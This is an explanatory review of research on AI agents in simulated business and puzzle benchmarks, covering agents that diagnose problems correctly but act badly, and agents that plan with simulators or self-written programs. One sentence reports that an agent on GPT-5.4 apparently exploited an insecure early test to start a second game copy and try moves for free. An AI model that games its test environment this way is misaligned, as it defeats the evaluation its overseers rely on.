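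There are six businesses, and each one appears in three versions, which makes 18 tasks:

- In a normal quarter, short deliveries do not affect later orders.
- In a customer-loss quarter, customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks.
- In a supplier-shock quarter, customers react in the same way, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier also delivers late and cancels orders much more often.

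Everything the agent can see on day 0 is identical in all three versions, so comparing them helps show why its behavior changes later. An agent might protect more customers as a quarter goes on for reasons unrelated to their reactions, for example because it has more cash. If the increase is just as large in the normal version, it is not a response to losing customers, but if it is much larger in the customer-loss version, the hidden reaction is the likely cause.

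Bansal and colleagues started with 42 candidate tasks and kept a type of consequence only if the buyer could do something about it and ignoring it lost at least 0.25% of normal sales in at least four of the six businesses. This selection makes failures easier to detect, but it overstates how often such consequences matter in everyday trade. They rejected falls in demand with an outside cause, for example, because these did too little damage. An agent that blames a large fall in orders on the market is therefore nearly always wrong in SMB Bench, though it would sometimes be right in a real business.

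### Profits with and without hidden consequences

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each task, which produced 859 valid runs. The table shows average profit per quarter for seven of the models, including the three that beat the fixed buying rule. The last column combines the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters.

| | All 18 tasks | Normal quarters | Quarters with consequences |
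|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,427 | $9,764 | $3,259 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Claude Opus 5.5 earned nearly as much as the fixed rule in normal quarters, so it was a competent buyer. It lost money only in quarters when short deliveries had later consequences. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the rule by about $2,500 in normal quarters but by only $48 in quarters with later consequences. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon gained their lead in the quarters with later consequences. Fable, Astra and Carbon each failed to beat the rule in at least one run.

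A scripted expert earned $10,795 on average, over $3,000 more than any model. It is a program that follows wholesalers' usual practices and sees only what the agent can see. It combines orders to save on delivery fees, keeps enough stock to last until the next delivery and protects all six customers from the first day. Like CEO-Bench's fixed rule, it relies on what its designers already knew.

A model can also succeed without learning anything during the quarter. By day 14, Gemini 4 Carbon had protected every customer in all its runs, in both normal and customer-loss quarters. It may have learned in training that restaurants resent missing deliveries, or it may have acted cautiously. Either way, its profit does not show that it can discover a delayed consequence for itself.

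### Did agents respond to losing customers?

The paired quarters provide a better test of such learning. For each model, Bansal and colleagues measured how much the share of protected orders rose between day 14 and day 88, and subtracted the rise in normal quarters. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for five of the 15 models for which they had this data.

| | Rise in customer-loss quarters | Rise in normal quarters | Difference (95% interval) |
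|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25.7 | 5.4 | 20.2 (−3.8 to 44.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 9.6 (−3.0 to 26.3) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.3 | 2.5 | 6.8 (−2.8 to 17.9) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.2 | 25.6 | −12.4 (−34.8 to 9.8) |

Claude Fable 5.1 added more protection in normal quarters, when no customers were reacting, than in customer-loss quarters. Its increase in customer-loss quarters therefore doesn't show that it learned from losing customers. None of the 15 models had an interval entirely above zero. But with only 18 runs of each kind per model, the intervals are wide, and Claude Fable 5.2 may well respond to customer losses. The test also misses anything an agent learned before day 14. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was already protecting 93.5% of orders by then in customer-loss quarters, compared with 77.5% in normal ones.

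In one of two versions of the same business, Grok 4.7 failed to learn that short deliveries reduced later orders. In both versions, it decided early on that there was no evidence of this effect and planned to leave protection off until it saw orders fall. This was harmless in the normal quarter. In the customer-loss quarter, the unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual size, yet on the last day Grok's notes still listed the customers' sensitivity to short deliveries as unverified.

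All six businesses are versions of one simulated trade, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of work. However, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) also reports little evidence that models learn from repeated play.

### Comparing notes with orders

Bansal and colleagues also compared what nine of the models wrote with what they ordered. In 107 of the 136 cases (78.7%) where a model wrote a numerical forecast of demand for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. After broccoli sold out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase. It kept ordering far less than suppliers were offering, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days.

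Ordering less than the forecast could be sensible if cash is tight or the product spoils quickly. To find out whether the larger order would have been more profitable, the researchers looked at weeks in which a product was out of stock at least 25% of the time and GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written in its notes that it should order more. The model raised its orders in only 8 of these 50 cases. The researchers then reran those quarters with the orders that the notes called for.

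The extra orders increased the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, which is a lot for a business in which a competent buyer keeps about 3% of sales as profit. But the replays cover only two models, and only products that had been out of stock for long periods, where extra stock was especially likely to be profitable, so they do not show that every order below a forecast was a mistake. Other evidence also suggests that the agents bought too little. All nine models bought less produce than the fixed rule, by 5% to 42%, and each model earned less in the runs where it bought less.

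For the delayed effect, Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In 12 (3.7%), it wrote this and protected all six customers within three days. Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not switch on protection until day 71.

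One run of Gemini 4 Argon shows how an agent can identify the cause. On day 2, the agent protected two customers and left four unprotected. On day 10, it noticed that the four unprotected customers had roughly halved their orders, while the two protected ones were ordering as much as before. A general fall in demand would probably have affected all six. The agent protected the remaining four that same morning.

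The figure of 3.7% understates how often agents handled the problem well. It excludes protection that a model switched on in the first two days, and an agent that protects everyone from the start has no falling orders to explain. Some models may also have made the connection in reasoning that is not public, since most providers release only summaries, which omit a lot. In 91 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had explained in its notebook why it was holding back an order, but the summaries never gave the reason. DeepSeek's full reasoning, which is public, gave the reason in 43 of 45 similar cases. The purchase records are complete, so what the agents did is much more certain than what they understood.

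Some agents also lost the notes they needed to trace a late effect. SMB Bench rejects any note longer than 4,000 bytes and returns a message to save it in parts. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to rewrite its whole notebook at once, and after 56% of its 1,949 rejected attempts, it did not save the note that day. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving anything, and those runs earned far less than its average. It could still query the sales records, but it lost its earlier conclusions.

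## Correct diagnosis, wrong action

In SMB Bench, Grok 4.7 often recognized that its short deliveries were reducing customers' orders, yet it never promptly protected all of those customers. This looks like a knowing-doing gap, but better knowledge might still help such an agent, because it can correctly blame its short deliveries without knowing how much profit it would save by preventing them.

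### Knowing the best button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap between diagnosis and action with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. They asked Gemma2 27B to follow the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The rule scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the agent has rarely tried, and picks the button with the highest score. The model played 64 games of 50 steps each, and at every step it had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and choose a button.

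The model identified the right button in 87% of its rationales. But even when its rationale was correct, it pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time, and the button it had calculated was right only 21% of the time.

This failure was fairly narrow, because the model mostly avoided buttons it had never pressed. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. Gemma2 27B is also a small, old model by current standards.

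*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found a similar pattern in three older models that had to order a single product before knowing the demand for it. The models tended to order too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones, and these biases persisted even when the models had the formula for the best order. Liu and colleagues attribute the biases to the models' architecture, but one of the three, GPT-4o, ordered almost optimally, so the biases aren't inevitable in language models.

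### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model's written rationale may not reflect what it has computed internally. To study a network's internal activity, researchers train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a fact from that activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) trained probes on three open models that played simple games against an opponent with fixed habits. The probes estimated those habits, and the researchers calculated the best reply to each estimate. In about 95% of games, that reply would have earned more than the model's own play.

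A probe shows what researchers can extract from a model, which may differ from what the model believes. In these games, a predictor that saw only the visible history did almost as well as the probe, because counting the opponent's past moves reveals most of its habits. But the models also played worse than their stated beliefs allowed, so the gap between belief and action doesn't depend on the probe.

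In the games, the models had little chance to use what they knew because they had to answer with a single letter. They often favoured the action labelled A, even when B was better. Adding the probe's estimates to the prompt changed their choices but did not reliably raise their payoffs. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between what the model knew and what it did mostly disappeared with two possible actions but returned with three.

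Studies of tool use also find a gap between knowing and acting. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), most wrong decisions about calling a tool came after the model had correctly judged internally whether it needed one. Reasoning before acting can greatly narrow this gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that always required a tool. It compared how often a model recognized the need but didn't call the tool with how often it called the tool without recognizing the need. For one large Qwen3 model, the difference was 43 percentage points without reasoning and 2 points with it.

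### Why an all-knowing oracle is not enough

Suppose a shop must choose between two orders before it knows whether next week will be busy. The profits are:

| | Busy week | Quiet week |
|---|---|---|
| Large order | $100 | −$40 |
| Small order | $30 | $30 |

The evidence supports a 60% chance of a busy week, so the large order has an expected profit of 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $40 = $44, compared with $30 for the small one. An oracle that knows what kind of week is coming would always choose the right order, for an expected profit of 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $30 = $72.

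One agent reads the evidence correctly but places the small order anyway. Another misreads the evidence, believes the chance of a busy week is only 20%, and places the small order because that belief makes it the better choice. Both fall $42 short of the oracle, so the shortfall doesn't distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong action. Even an agent that did everything right would fall $28 short. RetailBench's oracle reads hidden simulator data, so an agent that did everything right could fall short of it too.

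A fair oracle has only the information the agent has, so its expected earnings are $44. Measuring against it removes the unavoidable $28 from the shortfall, but both agents still fall $14 short. To tell them apart, a tester also needs to know what each agent believed.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits regret in a similar way, using the agent's estimated belief. For the agent that read the evidence correctly, the belief-action gap is $14 and the value of perfect information is $28. The paper applies this split to gpt-oss-20b moving through a small grid with a key and a locked door. Reasoning reduced the average belief-action gap from 0.47 to 0.27, on a scale of values inferred from the model's choices. But the value of perfect information rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better even though those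 beliefs had become less certain. These numbers are rough because the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, when it had four possible moves.

### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) combined a fair oracle with a record of the agent's beliefs. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to minimize total cost. Demand is usually about 20 units a week. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes at least three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

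Six hidden processes affect these costs: demand, the cheapest supplier's reliability, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and disruption at the Suez Canal. The agent sees only their symptoms, some of which are misleading. For example, the supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high, and a false alarm at the canal looks the same as the first week of a real closure. The agent must explain every order in writing, and another language model records which of the six processes the explanation names.

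The agent's actions never affect the hidden processes, so a random seed can fix all 26 weeks of events in advance. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds and compared each agent with two reference policies on the same events:

- **A fixed rule that ignores symptoms.** Each week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units. That is four weeks of average demand plus a safety margin.
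- **A fair oracle.** It receives the same weekly reports as the agent and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden state. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list.

The skill score places the agent's cost between the costs of these two policies:

skill = (fixed rule's cost − agent's cost) / (fixed rule's cost − oracle's cost).

Suppose the fixed rule spends $9,000 and the oracle $7,000. An agent that spends $8,000 has a skill of 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5. Another agent recognizes every problem but spends so much on air freight that its total reaches $9,600, so its skill is −600 / 2,000 = −0.3.

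### Similar diagnoses, different costs

In July 2026, Deb and Krishnan ran four models once on each seed. The skill column leaves out one seed where the fixed rule did better than the oracle.

| | Hidden problems named | Average delay in naming them | Average skill | Seeds on which it beat the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
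| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models were about equally good at naming problems but differed greatly in cost. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named problems fastest, but on average did worse than a rule that doesn't use symptoms. DeepSeek's average skill is somewhat misleading because a few seeds with very high costs pulled it below zero. It beat the rule on most seeds, and its median skill was 0.15.

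Agents lost money both by doing too little and by doing too much. On one seed, the port was congested from week 17 to week 24 while demand rose. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the problem in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order to wait for conditions to improve. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit as four or five weeks of supply. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. It was out of stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

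DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although it already had 117 in transit and sold about 20 a week. Its skill on that seed was −1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 made this kind of mistake too. On each of the nine seeds where its skill was negative, it spent more on air freight than the difference between its total cost and the fixed rule's.

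Deb and Krishnan also report how often shelves ran empty in weeks when the agent had correctly named a problem. This "knowing-doing rate" was between 24% and 34%, and it rose to between 34% and 43% on seeds with long port congestion. But it's a poor measure of the gap between diagnosis and action. Stockouts were less common (11% to 19%) in weeks when the agent missed a problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. An empty shelf can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, and an agent can avoid stockouts by overspending. Grok 4.5 had the lowest rate of the four models despite its negative skill.

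### How much did the agents know?

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting, not at interpreting the world. Several features of the test weaken this conclusion.

STOCKTAKE's prompt describes the main hidden processes and how they affect costs. It even explains that a false alarm at the canal looks like a real closure for one week. An agent therefore has to recognize causes from a list, which is easier than discovering them. In SMB Bench, the models weren't told that customers reacted to short deliveries, and they identified this cause in only 21% of the affected quarters. An agent's actions in STOCKTAKE also never change the hidden processes, so it doesn't have to work out whether it caused a fall in demand.

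The detection score also ignores false alarms. A model that named all six problems every week would detect 100% of them without delay. If it then spent money on problems that did not exist, the loss would look like a failure to act well, although the cause was a misdiagnosis. False alarms probably do not explain Claude Sonnet 5's losses, because about nine in ten of its air orders on its losing seeds coincided with a real disruption. Deb and Krishnan do not report this figure for Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

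The oracle sees the same reports as the agent but also has the simulator's true probabilities. Suppose the canal was on watch last week and traffic has now collapsed. The simulator moves from watch to a real closure with probability 0.5 and to a false alarm with probability 0.2, so the oracle can calculate that the closure is real with probability 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The agent has only a description in words. This may explain some of the difference between GPT-5.4's 0.62 and the oracle's 1.

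But it can't explain a negative score, because the fixed rule doesn't use those probabilities either. Nearly every number the rule needs is in the prompt, so an agent could have written a similar rule. Deb and Krishnan also discarded seeds on which the rule and the oracle cost about the same, which should have favoured agents that make good use of symptoms. The two negative averages are therefore the best evidence in STOCKTAKE that the agents acted badly on the information they had.

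### Naming a cause and predicting its effect

An agent can name a problem correctly without knowing how large it is or how long it will last. For example, STOCKTAKE records only that the agent named "demand", which could mean a four-week promotion with average sales of 26 units a week, a seasonal rise to 30 for up to eight weeks, or a long decline to 14. The agent needs to order about twice as much during the seasonal rise as during the decline. Similarly, "port" could mean a customs hold of about a week or two months of congestion.

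Claude Sonnet 5's mistake at the port may have been of this kind. It detected the congestion but forecast that the 104 units would arrive between weeks 23 and 25, so it underestimated the effect on its supplies. Deb and Krishnan correctly say that its record contains no detection error, but the record does contain a bad forecast. The models in CivWorldBench likewise often predicted the direction of an effect correctly but its size badly.

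Some apparent failures to act may have been sensible. Deb and Krishnan criticize GPT-5.4 for never inspecting a delivery in 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the defective units. In a delivery of 20 units with 6% defective, it recovers an average of 0.84 units. Each recovered unit saves $15 in repair costs and at most $20 in lost sales, so the inspection saves at most 0.84 × $35 ≈ $29 and would be worth its cost only for a larger delivery.

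Giving the agents the oracle's probabilities and a forecast of when delayed shipments will arrive could separate the two explanations. If their costs fell sharply, they had lacked knowledge about effects. If they still ordered badly, the problem would be how they choose actions.

### What happens when agents get the facts

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) ran a similar experiment on other tasks, including household simulations, customer service and coding. They mainly tested 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning. The six most accurate systems in the study, including the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol, had answered every factual question about the situation correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they chose a wrong action.

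Li and colleagues warn that a wrong action after correct factual answers doesn't prove the system failed at deciding. Factual questions can support that conclusion only if, for each set of answers, at least one action is right in every situation that fits them. STOCKTAKE's labels don't meet this condition, since "demand is a problem" can call for a larger order or a smaller one. Some of the "wrong" actions were also as good as the official answer. In one of the simulated environments, this was true of 96% of the errors GPT-6.1 Sol made after answering every factual question correctly.

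The researchers therefore built situations in which a few facts and an ordered list of rules fully determine the right action. JEV, one of the fast systems, chose correctly 79% of the time from the full history and 100% of the time from a list of the facts alone. When the researchers added JEV's own earlier answers to the history, it reached 97%. JEV already had the facts but had trouble collecting them from a long record and applying the rules. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly 93% of the time from the full history, and most of its errors involved a misread fact, so the main difficulty differed between the systems.

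Facts helped less in realistic situations. On household tasks, giving JEV a list of relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised its accuracy by 16. JEV mostly lacked a plan. A planner can supply the next sub-goal in household tasks, but a shop's owner could give an agent that kind of help only if they already knew the best order.

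Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, also found that the most useful help depends on the task. They gave small Qwen3 models either perfect information about the current state or a hint about the next step. State information helped most when the models searched a branching tree but made little difference when they crossed a grid, where next-step hints helped more.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence that choosing actions can limit an agent's performance separately from diagnosis. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that gather evidence before answering, for example by lifting cups to find a hidden object. Before each action, the agent listed the answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still contained several answers, the models answered anyway on 3% to 68%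 of turns before training and 0.1% to 2.2% after. The trained agents answered correctly more often because they waited for enough evidence, although their lists did not become consistently more accurate.

### When models do act on their beliefs

The gap between diagnosis and action is much smaller in some other settings. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions about medical screening, a social deduction game and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a single number representing the model's belief predicted most of its answers well, including its decisions. Weaker models were much less consistent. In cancer treatment questions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models mentioned the correct next step but failed to choose it in only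 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. A small gap doesn't prove good judgement, because the model with the smallest gap committed to an answer more readily, often a wrong one.

These are single decisions, and most of those in Smolin and Wilder are choices between two options. A shop agent must also decide how much to order, spend money now to avoid a later loss, and keep following its plan for weeks. Writing down its beliefs may not be enough. *Beyond Memory* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks also needed to check their written beliefs for consistency and repair any that went wrong.

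SMB Bench's audits suggest that the gap between diagnosis and action persists in newer models on long tasks. In the quarters that Bansal and colleagues replayed, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had identified the cause of their lost sales and written down a remedy, but they rarely carried it out, which reduced their profit.

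## Giving agents simulators and code to consult

In several of these tests, agents recognized a problem but misjudged how much an action would help or how long it would take. A simulator might help because the agent can try an action there before paying for it. Planning with a simulator usually follows a loop:

1. The agent proposes several actions, such as ordering 20, 40 or 60 crates of milk.
2. The simulator predicts what would follow from each one.
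3. The agent, or a separate scoring program, compares the predictions and picks an action.
4. The agent takes that action in the real world.
5. If the result differs from the prediction, the agent corrects the simulator.

A simulator can also check a single action that the agent has already chosen, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out. Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation, because with five possible orders a day there are 78,125 ways to order for a week. But an agent that looks only one day ahead will miss delayed consequences.

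Researchers have tried three kinds of simulator:

- **The language model itself.** The agent writes down what it expects each action to do. This needs no preparation, but the prediction can contain only what the model already knows.
- **A separately trained model.** This model learns from records of actions and their results, so it may know things that the agent doesn't. *Seer* (2026), for example, uses past research sessions to train a simulator that predicts what a tool will return, and reuses it with different agents.
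- **A program.** The agent writes the rules of its surroundings in code, which it can run thousands of times and test against its records. Chu and colleagues consider environments built from code and databases more reliable than ones that a language model improvises.

### The first systems

RAP (2023) used one language model both to propose steps and to predict their results. It combined these predictions with Monte Carlo tree search, which focuses on the most promising branches of a tree of possible futures. Tree of Thoughts (2023) and LATS (2024) also searched such trees. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) says that the language model in these two systems scored intermediate steps and so used its predictive ability only implicitly.

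In 2024, WebDreamer applied the idea to websites. Before each click, GPT-4o described the result it expected from each candidate action, then scored the descriptions. This raised its success rate on one set of web tasks from 26% to 37%. Chen and Chen (2026) object in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* that such comparisons don't show that the predictions themselves helped, because they remove the whole simulation, including any useful description of each action.

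WMA, also from 2024, trained a separate model to predict how web pages change. In its experiments, an agent chose far better when it saw the true outcome of each action. But when a language model without this training made the predictions, the agent could do worse than with no simulation. In the same year, WorldCoder and Code World Models had language models write simulators as Python programs.

### Agents with an exact copy of their world

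An agent with a simulator can do badly because the simulator's predictions are wrong or because the agent uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out wrong predictions in four game and robot tasks by using a copy of the environment as the simulator. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets. At every turn, the agent chose an action and whether to take it in the task itself or only in the copy.

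The table shows results for six of the nine models. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model used the copy at least once.

| | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | over 99% |
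| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the copy. The gains for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are small enough to be due to chance, although GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task.

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Five models consulted it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. This may have been reasonable, because the generator sometimes produced confusing images, and access to it made almost no difference to accuracy. Overall, Qian and colleagues report that agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received.

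They trace the failures to three points in the loop:

- **Deciding what to simulate.** Agents often tested only the answer they already favoured. A shop agent that plans to order 60 crates might simulate 60 and never find out that 40 would earn more.
- **Interpreting the prediction.** A vague request produced an ambiguous prediction, which then misled the agent.
- **Acting on it.** Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress.

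Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less, but this does not show that simulation did harm, because a hard case could cause both the extra calls and the failure. When Qian and colleagues intervened by forcing agents to simulate every action first, average success fell on all four tasks, which is better evidence of harm.

But that fall may have a simpler explanation. In Qian and colleagues' published algorithm, a simulated step uses one of the agent's limited turns, as a real step does. If the experiments followed it exactly, an agent that had to simulate every action would have had only about half as many real moves. The required price checks in Project Vend, which helped, did not limit the agent in this way.

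The models Qian and colleagues tested are also old. The newest was GPT-5, and they left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. Newer agents sometimes look for a simulator on their own. In an early, insecure version of a puzzle-game test, an agent running on GPT-5.4 apparently started a second copy of the game so it could try out moves without using up its own.

### What perfect foresight adds

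The closest later test, by Chen and Chen in November 2026, did not let the language model decide when or what to simulate. Their harness showed the model four possible actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, each with a note. The model scored every action, and the harness picked the one with the highest score. Chen and Chen varied only the notes. A planning program worked out the best action at each of 1,590 decision points.

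| Note beside each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True results, attached to the wrong actions | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

All three models chose better when they saw true results and worse when the results were mixed up, so they were reading the notes. Even a fairly small model can use accurate predictions when a harness submits the questions and arranges the answers, which the agents in Qian and colleagues' study had to do themselves.

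Part of the gain came from information that a realistic simulator could not supply, such as what the agent would find on opening a cupboard. When Chen and Chen hid newly revealed objects, the gain for the two larger models shrank from about 8 points to about 2.5. An exact copy of a shop would similarly reveal tomorrow's demand, so tests with exact copies overstate how much a realistic simulator can help.

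Rakhsha and colleagues used LUMINA, their set of three small games, to estimate how much agents could gain from other kinds of help. Across the games, next-step hints helped more consistently than exact descriptions of the current state. Shortening the agent's history helped Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 or 32 billion.

A perfect plan did not always help much. In one game, the agent removes items from a list by position, and each removal shifts the items after it. Gemma 3 models gained very little from hints in this game but improved a lot when given the exact current list or a shortened history. An agent that doesn't know what is in its cold store has a similar problem, because a simulator that starts from the wrong stock level will recommend the wrong purchase order.

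Errors also compounded in LUMINA. On long tasks, agents chose a best action more than 60% of the time but almost never succeeded. In the list game, agents cannot recover from even one mistake. All the models were small or old, so the size of the gains may be different for current agents.

### Why imagining the result can still help

The models' own predictions helped over whole games, although they did not improve single decisions. Qwen3.8-27B finished 81.3% of 134 new games when it scored actions without notes, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with true results. Most of the predictions were wrong. When the model predicted that it would find the object it needed, the object was there only 32% of the time.

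Chen and Chen attribute this to the information the notes brought back to the model's attention. When they replaced the predictions with notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place, the agent still got two thirds of the gain. With its own predictions, the agent also returned less often to places it had already visited. The predictions therefore seem to have worked mainly as reminders. Writing out the expected result of each order might similarly remind a shop agent that a supplier delivered late last month, even if its sales forecast is poor.

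An agent can learn something new from a simulator only if the simulator contains knowledge the agent lacks. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on single decisions rose by 5 points when it used predictions from the larger Qwen model.

### Trained simulators and other people's decisions

A separately trained simulator can supply such knowledge, but it doesn't always improve the agent's performance. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) presents WorldEvolver, which shows the agent only selected predictions. It had the highest success rate in both settings of ScienceWorld, a game about simple experiments. In ALFWorld, it tied with an agent that had no simulator in one setting and did worse in the other.

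Most of these tests take place in worlds that change only when the agent acts, but a shop also depends on what suppliers, customers and competitors decide. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured how much harder this makes prediction, using records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the next board, and it got the whole board right 65% of the time when it saw everyone's orders but 21% when it saw only one player's. In the phases with the most interaction, the same restriction lowered its accuracy from 31% to 2%, no better than assuming that all the other players would do nothing.

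The drop was much smaller on the prediction market Polymarket, where the trained model correctly predicted the direction of price changes 66% of the time when given everyone's orders and 60% when given only the agent's. Ni and colleagues suggest that a large order may move the price, so the trader needs to know less about everyone else. Similarly, a small shop can use its own actions to help predict what will be on its shelves, but not to predict a competitor's next price cut.

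### Writing the rules as a program

ARC-AGI-3 has become the main test of agents that write their own simulators. It consists of abstract, turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, the rules and the goal. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with people playing for the first time. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1%.

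In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had an agent write each game's rules as a Python program. The agent replayed its past actions in the program and checked that every predicted screen matched the recorded one exactly. It also simplified the program regularly, since a simpler rule that fits the same evidence is more likely to hold on the next level. It then planned inside the program, and a helper tool carried out the plan in the real game one move at a time, stopping at the first wrong prediction. With GPT-5.5, this agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

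*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) compared four versions of the agent to find out which parts mattered. The first only had to describe the rules in words. The second had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify it regularly, and the fourth had to do both and check the program by replay. All four could run Python at any time. The table gives their scores on the public games. The GPT-5.6 Sol runs used an updated harness.

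| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34% | 34% | 31% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41% | 45% | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59% | 51% | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73% | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92% | – | – | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96% | – | – | 99% |

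A better model or more reasoning usually helped more than any change to the simulator. Requiring a program without further checks made GPT-5.5 slightly worse. The version with checks ranked first in every row, but it used about two to three times as much computing as the words-only version. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with the words-only version, using 41% fewer actions than people did.

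Each version played each game only once, so one unlucky game can change an average by up to 4 points, and several of the gaps in the table are smaller than that. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data may have included material about those games. The scores do not show how well these agents would do on the benchmark's private games.

### Typical errors in agents' programs

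The most damaging error is to settle early on a wrong rule and keep planning with it. The checked version with GPT-5.5 scored 5% on one game at extra high effort, but 86% on the same game at lower effort. In another run, which Rodionov excluded because a computer restart had interrupted the set, the agent took 1,008 actions on a level that people finish in 61. He later added a prompt that told a struggling agent to look for overlooked evidence and form a new hypothesis. The average score rose from 75% to 82%, although a faster game client may have contributed.

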